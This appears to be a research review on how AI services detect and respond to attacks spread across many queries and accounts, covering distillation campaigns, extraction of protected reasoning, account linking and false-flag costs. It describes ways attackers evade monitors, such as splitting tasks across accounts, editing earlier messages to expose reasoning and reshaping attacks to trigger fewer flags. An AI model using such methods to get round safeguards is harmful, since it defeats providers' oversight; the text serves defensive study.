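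A service also has to decide which users to count when it measures the inconvenience of refusals. In one test on the new families, matched harmless requests made up 0.061% of all harmless traffic. The monitor with perfect recognition refused about a quarter of them, but that would be only 155 refusals per million harmless requests. A more realistic monitor that matched requests against known pieces would have to refuse about 930 per million to stop every one-try attack. A company might well accept either rate.

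Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic makes such a policy's refusals look rare without changing their effect on the people refused. They are right that those people are affected just as much, but their 1% limit is also a choice. A service that protected only its most dangerous tasks might reasonably refuse a much larger share of the matched requests.

### What would give the service more to go on

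Sun and colleagues' result does not rule out defenses that use information from outside the requests or limit what an attacker can do with the answers. The most direct such defense is reliable identity. If each person could have only one account, all the pieces of a task would be in one linked group, and a monitor that follows the account could look for the whole task.

Linking accounts to one person requires someone to check who people are. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) recounts John Douceur's finding that a distributed system without a central authority generally can't stop one party from posing as many. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that governments that already hold identity records check each person and issue tokens containing no personal information. Each person could use only a limited number of tokens at each site in a given period.

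Limiting the number of tokens does not by itself stop a decomposition attack, because an attacker who can open ten unlinkable sessions in a period can split a task into ten pieces and send one through each. SyRA, a system described in the same paper, gives each person one lasting pseudonym per service, and different services can't link those pseudonyms. A service could then group one person's requests without learning their name, but this would not stop several people from working together or an attacker from buying access to other people's identities.

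Making accounts expensive does little against an attack that needs only a few of them. To add $1,000 to the cost of a ten-account attack, the service would have to charge $100 per account, and honest new users would pay the same.

Attackers can also share expenses between accounts. If a phone number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another $0.10 to set up, ten accounts cost $11 with separate numbers but $3 with two shared numbers. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates based on one number per account overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number would prevent this saving without raising the price for someone who needs only one account.

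An attacker might also defeat a rule that trusts familiar accounts by keeping accounts until they no longer look new. *Beyond Identity Creation (2026)* studies systems that require users to spend resources to keep an identity active as well as to create it. If keeping *s* accounts active for *T* periods takes at least *sT*/*A* times the resources an honest user spends on one account in one period, then keeping ten accounts for 30 one-day periods takes at least 300 times as much when *A* is 1. If the attacker's hardware is four times as fast as an honest user's, *A* is 4 and the minimum falls to 75 times.

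Authorization makes access to sensitive help depend on who is asking and for what purpose. A service might write certain security tools only for customers who have shown that they are responsible for the system involved. This gives the monitor a basis for treating two identical requests differently. An attacker with ten anonymous accounts can't get the restricted help through any of them, but neither can harmless users who make the same requests without authorization.

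The provider can also control how its output is used. If an agent runs a program inside the provider's restricted environment, the provider can see which system the program contacts, information the request did not contain, and can block the connection. This protection lasts only while the program stays in that environment. Once the provider has sent someone the code as text, they can copy it and combine it with anything else they have.

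## What have AI companies seen on their own services?

Sun and colleagues assume in their proofs that an attacker's accounts contain no evidence of who controls them. Real attackers often leave such evidence. In several operations that AI companies disclosed in 2026, the accounts shared payment methods, sent nearly identical prompts or became active at the same times.

The most detailed disclosures concern distillation, which means training one AI model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but in the disputed cases, a company secretly collects a competitor's outputs in violation of the competitor's terms of service. The collector doesn't need to overcome the model's randomness, because almost any good answer is useful, but does need a great many answers and usually spreads the requests over many accounts. These cases therefore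 test how well a service finds coordinated accounts, and provide less evidence about attackers who repeat one query until it succeeds.

### What linked 24,000 accounts

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The company attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI developers.

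Individually, the prompts looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many real customers might. The operation stood out because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic then used network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to help attribute the accounts to particular companies.

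Anthropic combined repetition and timing from the query history with payment methods and network addresses from other records, which a text-only monitor like TwinGate would not have. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts it could have linked from the prompts alone.

Banning the accounts did not end the campaigns. The companies bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Khilar's detectors lost track of attackers when harmless accounts diluted their traffic, and requests from a proxy service's other paying customers have the same diluting effect.

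Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many accounts switching at the same time could help link those accounts to each other, although many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day.

### How little each account has to send

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies that Anthropic had identified by September 2026. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Google disclosed a much smaller campaign of just over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

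OpenAI reported a different kind of campaign the same month, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The attackers wanted the model's protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They got the model to reproduce this record by carrying encrypted material from one conversation into another. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the pattern on July 24 and 25.

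The table shows how heavily each campaign used its accounts. The last column assumes that the counts of accounts and requests cover the same period.

| Campaign | Accounts or users | Requests | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
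| Moonshot, one operation | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | about 6 |
| OpenAI's July case | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |

A limit on each account's traffic might catch an account that sends 860 requests a day, but not one that sends two or six. In OpenAI's case, thousands of users were making the same unusual kind of request within two days, so the pattern was visible only across accounts.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests to Claude from its own customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model, and saving at least some of Claude's answers for training. The requests came from real people with their own purposes, so they lacked the repetition that a similarity measure detects. Any evidence had to come mainly from the accounts and the network that carried the requests.

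Alibaba's campaign shows how cheaply an attacker can replace banned accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At the fake-account prices given earlier, passing the text-message checks for 5,000 accounts would cost about $1,300 in the United States or $25,000 in Japan, which is little for a company training a leading model. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linked accounts may have a shared supplier rather than a single attacker behind them. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious activity to an organization and act against all of its accounts together.

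OpenAI banned accounts, tightened sign-up controls, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users move protected material between conversations. By July 28, when OpenAI considered the operation fully disrupted, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The bug fix probably matters most in the long run, because it blocks this method however many accounts an attacker has. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness in August, so the bans may have come before a full repair.

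The earliest activity dated from the first week of July, about four weeks before the disruption. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted it on July 1. OpenAI calls it the "earliest observed activity", which could mean that staff noticed it at the time or that they found it later by searching old records. A later search can show how an attack began, but it can't stop the model from answering the attacker's first queries.

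### When every conversation looks ordinary

Distillation campaigns are relatively easy to spot because they need so many answers from the model. The cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was harder to spot. Each of its small tasks looked like routine security work, so the evidence was in the sessions taken together.

Anthropic suspects that a state sponsored this campaign. It has since found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Publicly available software for running AI agents now reproduces much of the setup. Split operations may therefore become more common, and they may involve too few requests to trigger a detector tuned for distillation.

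Anthropic's September report also describes a network of more than 20 dating apps whose Chinese operator used Claude to pose as human users. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The operator's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception.

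Reading the exchanges together would reveal thousands of similar personas, but an honest companion app would produce the same pattern. This operator differed in advertising its service as fully human, which it did outside the conversations. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first found the network, but says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts from proxy networks like the one this operator used.

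A service can also start with a group of users and search their query histories. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine intent in such fields, and that a service also needs retained data and information about the user's account and institution.

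OpenAI described the same difficulty a year earlier in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It placed a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. These requests are the real counterparts of Sun and colleagues' matched harmless requests, but neither company has published how common they are.

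### Campaigns that cross from one company to another

An attacker can also divide requests among several companies, so even one company's complete query history covers only part of the campaign. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of spreading requests over several AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers, and of switching routes automatically when one stops working. Some resellers also hide who sent each request, according to the agencies.

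The agencies recommend that companies compare activity with one another. They also list signs to look for within one service, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. These signs would be more useful for detecting Alibaba's accounts at their peak than accounts that send a few requests a day. OpenAI focuses more on what users are doing. Semafor reports that the company uses machine learning and human reviewers to find people who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

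The agencies also recommend subtly worsening the answers given to suspected distillers. This is similar to hiding Blacklight's refusals, which slowed some attackers but not others. The agencies report that the accused companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get poor answers without knowing why.

The advisory names the companies and the models they allegedly distilled, but its main account doesn't give the technical evidence for each attribution. At least one of its dates also looks wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. The mistake may be minor, but outsiders can't check the underlying records to find out.

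eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9 as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for linking a "core cluster" of its July case to people working for Moonshot. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was related. Anthropic gives more detail, including overlaps between request metadata and the public profiles of Moonshot staff, but it also withholds the data.

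A service can establish from prompts and timing that 4,000 users are acting together without knowing who employs them, so doubts about who ran a campaign don't undermine the evidence of coordination.

### What reduced extraction by 90% or more

On October 12, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defenses had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The figure refers to reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens than before.

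Query-history detection was only one of the measures in use. The table sorts what the two companies have disclosed, including OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which came out later, on November 20.

| Kind of measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Query history | Tools that look for coordinated accounts; tighter limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning | Investigation of coordinated campaigns; bans on whole networks |
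| Checks on requests | Classifier for extraction attempts | Safeguards for individual requests and responses |
| Account checks | Identity checks after signs of abuse | Tighter sign-up controls |
| Product changes | Summarized reasoning; limits on editing earlier messages; charges for some blocked requests | Bug fix; models trained to resist extraction |

The product changes probably explain much of the reduction, because they also work against undetected accounts. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic trained one model on Claude's full reasoning and another on summaries. The model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Showing only summaries makes each stolen answer less useful, though a distiller can still learn a good deal from them.

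Another change makes bans more useful. Editing the earlier messages that Claude's reasoning depends on is a common way to get Claude to reveal that reasoning, and accounts opened after August 31, 2026 can't do it. A distiller who loses an older account can now replace it only with a restricted one, whereas before the change they lost little more than the price of the account.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. At Alibaba's peak rate, though, a network of 3,500 accounts would still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, so detection costs the company money even when it works.

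许 puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1% but doesn't say what that is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of harmless requests, the classifier would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 in every million. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Neither company has given an error rate for bans on linked accounts, where one mistake could affect a whole group of users.

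OpenAI's main result also concerns how well the model itself resists extraction. In the company's internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Six AI models made the attempts, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

If the percentages refer to independent tries, an attacker needs four tries for a 95% chance of success at the old rate and about 1,500 at the new one. But Anthropic has seen an AI developer send Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

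At a 0.2% success rate, 12,000 tries would produce about 24 successes. The attacker could then repeat the techniques that worked, so later tries would succeed far more often. The trial run is the best time for a query-history defense to intervene, since it leaves thousands of failed attempts at the same goal. Anthropic doesn't report whether it noticed the trial run before the larger campaign began.

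凤凰网 adds that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. This figure does not show how well the enforcement works. Bans could rise because detection has improved, attacks have increased or the company has become less careful about whom it bans.

### Figures that would show how well detection works

All these disclosures cover only the operations that the companies caught. Even the reductions they report depend on what they can detect. Suppose distillers take 100 million exchanges a month and the service detects 80 million. New defenses cut the true number to 20 million, but the remaining attackers hide better and the service detects only 4 million. The company would then measure a 95% reduction, although the real one was 80%.

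Attackers may also have switched to other models. Anthropic observed Zhipu abandoning Claude Fable, which had stronger cybersecurity safeguards, for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. A fall in extraction from one model can therefore overstate the fall across the industry.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of harm. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the campaigns disclosed in February could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. But training on another model's outputs is difficult and sometimes makes the model being trained worse. Both companies have also used their disclosures to argue for stronger export controls, so they have an interest in how the public sees these cases.

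Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many attacks took place. A company could estimate its rate by having testers run secret campaigns on the live service, with different numbers of accounts and requests per account. If the monitoring team found 40 of 50 such campaigns, the estimated detection rate for attacks of that kind would be 80%. The results should include how many answers the testers obtained before the first ban, because a campaign can succeed before its accounts are banned.

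Companies could also estimate how many campaigns they miss by comparing two detection methods, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice. Suppose one method finds 60 campaigns, another finds 40, and 30 appear on both lists. The first method has found three quarters of the second's campaigns. If it finds the same share of all campaigns, there are about 80. The two methods together have found 70, so they have missed about 10. The best-hidden campaigns probably escape both methods, which would make this estimate a minimum.

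To show what the query history contributes, a company would have to report results with and without it, while keeping account checks and product restrictions the same. It would also need to publish the share of harmless accounts it bans, how many of those bans are overturned on appeal, and how soon banned attackers return.

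## What should follow a match, and what does it cost ordinary users?

A match shows that queries are similar, but not why. The service's response has to hinder attackers without doing much harm to users who sent similar queries for innocent reasons. On a large service, innocent users can account for nearly all the flags, even when the detector is accurate.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, and 100 of them are part of attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attack queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of the flags are correct.

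A flagged query is about 900 times as likely as an average query to belong to an attack, but attacks are so rare that the flagged query is still probably harmless. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 111,000 harmless queries.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. If it clears 99% of them and keeps 90% of the correct flags, 81 correct and 100 false flags remain, so about 45% are correct. The second check needs to use different evidence, because another similarity measure would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first.

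### Harmless traffic that looks repetitive

Ordinary use can fill the query history with near-duplicates. A security camera may send a picture of the same street every few seconds, a programmer may run the same hundred test prompts after every change to an app, and a company may paste each customer complaint into the same page of instructions.

In the mixed-traffic test by Lee and colleagues, Blacklight received 50 attack queries, 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. On ImageNet, 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless, and most of the false flags came from the stills. If Blacklight caught 91% of the attack queries, as the reported averages suggest, it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the service with 10 million queries a day would have about 47,000 false flags a day, and 99.8% of all flags would be wrong.

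Such errors also affect the same customers repeatedly. At the 1.74% rate measured for Blacklight on video, a customer who sends 1,000 frames could expect about 17 flags. A service could let customers register cameras and test programs in advance, or compare only the parts of a template that change. It would have to limit these exemptions, since an attacker could apply for one too.

### What each response reveals

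| Response | What the attacker learns | Effect on a user flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | This query was too similar to an earlier one | Loses one answer |
| Ban the account at once | The latest query probably triggered the ban | Loses the account |
| Ban after a random delay | Some recent query triggered the ban | Loses the account and has less idea why |
| Repeat the earlier answer | The service treats the two queries as the same | Gets nothing new, or an answer to a different question |
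| Answer misleadingly | Little, unless the attacker tests the answers | Gets a wrong answer without warning |
| Slow the user down | Recent activity reached some limit | Waits, and automated work may fail |
| Send the case to a person | Nothing until the person acts | A stranger may read private material |

Refusing a flagged query does the least damage per mistake. In the example above, 10,000 false flags would deny users 10,000 answers a day, while immediate bans could lock up to 10,000 people out of their accounts. Li and colleagues chose refusal for Blacklight partly for this reason, but they note that it works only if the detector catches most of an attack's queries. Each refusal also helped adaptive attackers find Blacklight's threshold.

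Chen and colleagues suggest waiting a random time before banning an account, which hides the query that triggered the ban but gives the attacker more answers. Their detector can flag an attack at the 51st query. If the ban came 50 queries later on average, the attacker would get about 101 answers from each account, and the Boundary Attack would use up about 146 accounts instead of 288.

Slowing a user down is easier to reverse than banning them. It works best against attacks that need thousands of queries, but does little against a decomposition attack that sends one request from each of ten accounts.

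A human reviewer can consider context that the detector lacks, but the model may keep answering the attacker during the review. Reviewing 10,090 flags a day at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or more than 100 full-time reviewers, so a service needs to narrow down the flags first. It can also ask the customer for an explanation. In July 2025, Microsoft's policy for Azure OpenAI was to email customers after confirming abuse and usually let them explain or fix the problem before suspending them, except in severe or repeated cases.

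### Repeating the first answer

The earlier attacker's jailbreak prompt works 1% of the time, so the attacker needs about 300 tries, each of which draws a new answer. If the service stores its first answer and returns it for every exact repeat, the chance of success stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries. Averaging also fails, because 100 copies of one noisy score contain no more information than one copy.

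This works only if the service reuses the answer itself. Sun and colleagues describe TwinGate as reusing only the decision on an earlier request, so if it allowed a prompt once, the model would still produce a new answer to each repeat.

Once the attacker alters the prompt, the protection depends on the similarity measure. If the measure recognizes 95% of altered versions, 300 versions still give the attacker 15 fresh draws and a 14% chance of success.

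A looser measure would catch more of them but would also give ordinary users answers to the wrong questions. Some companies already reuse answers to similar prompts to cut computing costs, a method called semantic caching. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) replayed prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and counted a match when two prompts' encodings had a similarity of at least 0.90. In 84.2% of the matches, the two prompts were different requests.

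Sharing stored answers between users can also reveal what other people asked, because a stored answer arrives sooner than a new one. *Mirage* (2026) measured a difference of 70 to 450 milliseconds. An attacker who timed the answers identified a secret from someone else's query 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. *Mirage* proposes a query-history defense that looks for a burst of near-duplicate queries trying one name or detail after another.

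A separate store for each account would prevent the leak, but an attacker could then get a newly sampled answer from each account. Some users also repeat a prompt to get a different answer, such as another version of a poem. A service might therefore reuse answers only for prompts that its other safeguards flag as suspicious.

### Misleading answers when both sides adapt

A misleading answer hides that the service has detected anything. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built an image defense that returns the classifier's second most likely label when it suspects an attack. They then used reinforcement learning to train both the defense and the attacks.

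The defense compares each query's encoding with that of the last query it judged to be part of an attack. If the two are within a certain radius, it returns the second label. The simple version uses a fixed radius, while the adaptive version learns to choose one for each query. The adaptive attacker learns to adjust the attack's settings and, in some tests, to disguise its images.

The researchers tested two label-only attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. Each attack had up to 5,000 queries to turn an image with the desired wrong label into a close copy of the original image. On CIFAR-10, the starting image was on average about 20 units of pixel distance from the original, and the attack succeeded if it got within 3 units. The table shows the share of 100 attempts that succeeded against ordinarily trained classifiers.

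| Defense | Attack | BAGS, CIFAR-10 | HSJA, CIFAR-10 | BAGS, digits | HSJA, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 78% | 74% |
| Fixed radius | Standard | 0% | 7% | 22% | 2% |
| Fixed radius | Adaptive | 93% | 85% | 29% | 61% |
| Trained, then frozen | Adaptive | 30% | 2% | 39% | 36% |
| Retrained against that attack | Frozen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both learning, attacker's best run | Adaptive | 5% | 23% | 8% | 36% |
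| Both learning, defender's best run | Adaptive | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The side that adapted last usually had the advantage. The paper reports that attackers succeeded at most 36% of the time when both sides learned at once, which it presents as the worst case for the defense. But attackers reached 39% on digits against a defense that had stopped learning. That case may be more realistic, since a company would probably test each update before using it.

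When trained only against other attacks, the defense also had trouble with OARS combined with HSJA. This attack succeeded 50% of the time on CIFAR-10, the same rate it achieved against Blacklight. Retraining the defense against OARS reduced the rate to 5%.

On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the classifier's accuracy on harmless users' images only slightly, from 91.69% to at least 91.37%. But a loss of 0.32 percentage points would mean 32,000 more wrong answers a day on a service with 10 million daily queries. Users may believe those wrong labels, whereas they would know to try again or complain if the service refused to answer. The harmless images were also unrelated to one another, so the test is weak evidence of how the defense would affect cameras and other sources of repetitive traffic.

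Li and colleagues considered misleading answers for Blacklight and saw two further problems. The service needs more computation and record-keeping to produce these answers, and it must avoid accidentally giving an attacker a correct one.

### Flags as the attacker's real cost

A service can also let flags add up before it acts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should judge an image attack by how many flags it sets off as well as by how many queries it makes. They study filters for prohibited content, where a flag means that the filter has recognized a picture as prohibited. Counting these flags requires a history for each account but no similarity measure. The attacker's cost is

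cost = *Q* × *c* + *F* × *c*ꜰ

where *Q* is the total number of queries, *c* is the basic cost of each, *F* is the number of flagged queries and *c*ꜰ is the extra cost of a flag. Attackers who minimize only *Q* do badly by this measure. Between 50% and 84% of the queries in the standard attacks that the researchers tested were flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to set off fewer flags. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, a standard attack called RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, of which only 79 were flagged. Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. If the attacker changed accounts at that point, the standard attack would use 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. At the fake-account prices given earlier, the redesign would save only about $3 in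 the United States and $64 in Japan.

Avoiding flags can also take far more queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that one of the redesigned attacks made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. They consider the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, and assume that it suspends an account after ten violations. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the unflagged ones would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit. Attacks that took both kinds of query into account used up to 40% fewer resources in some settings. A service is therefore better protected if it limits both flags and total traffic.

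*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. That is plausible if the service can link those queries to each other, but seven flags on each of 12 accounts would be easy to miss among thousands of false positives.

Waiting for several flags also protects most ordinary users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries at random. A customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag but only about one chance in 12,000 of seven or more. The rule protects the customer with 1,000 video frames much less, because with an expected 17 flags, that customer would almost certainly reach seven.

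### What the service has to keep

Storing encodings instead of pictures, as Chen and colleagues do, only partly protects users' privacy. Anyone with access to the encoder and the stored encodings can encode a particular picture and look for a match to check whether a user sent it.

Someone with the secret salt can run the same check on Blacklight's hashes, but the hashes make it much harder to recover an unknown picture. After rounding, each of the 20 values in a segment has about six possible levels, so there are about 6²⁰, or 3.7 million billion, possible segments. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about six weeks to test them all, and would then have 50 coarse strips of the picture without knowing where they belong. Blacklight's designers suggest replacing the salt whenever the service clears its store. If the service also deletes the old salt, a leaked copy of old fingerprints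 reveals very little.

Hashes aren't enough for a monitor like the one Brown and colleagues built, because its judge has to read the conversations. A language model service therefore often has to protect stored text by limiting who can read it and how long it is kept.

Under Anthropic's 30-day policy for its most capable models, staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic may also keep flagged material for longer than 30 days. A false flag can therefore reduce a user's privacy even if the service never refuses a request or bans the user.

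### When a company promises to keep nothing

A strict promise of zero data retention rules out most of these defenses, because it leaves no earlier queries to compare a new one with. The service could keep a hash to recognize exact repeats, but a contract might count that as retention, and the hash wouldn't match reworded prompts.

OpenAI requires business customers to get approval for zero retention. In August, it previewed monitoring software for those customers called Private Safety Processing. The content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI says a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content.

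This keeps the content from staff, but the software still has to read it. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because OpenAI can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was justified. An innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to show the flag was wrong. Attacks spread over several customers may also be harder to find if each customer's history is kept in a separate place. The system would need to compare histories and stop malicious customers from deleting or altering their own.

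Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from its 30-day data retention rule in September after complaints from businesses that handle sensitive information. The rule remains the standard policy, so the headline overstates the change. Anthropic is introducing customer-controlled storage as an option, in phases from fall 2026.

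### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A company can also study misuse through summaries. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, describes each group and removes groups with too few conversations or users. Another language model then checks the descriptions for private information.

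The minimum group size protects individuals but can hide a small attack. If the minimum is 50 conversations, a decomposition attack with ten requests disappears unless its requests fall into larger groups, and the descriptions of those groups may not mention them. A lower minimum would reveal more attacks but also more about individual users. Regrouping all past conversations takes so much computation that this approach is better suited to finding campaigns afterwards than to live monitoring.

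The summaries can leak private information too. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract it despite these protections, so a company that relies on summaries still has to restrict who can see them.
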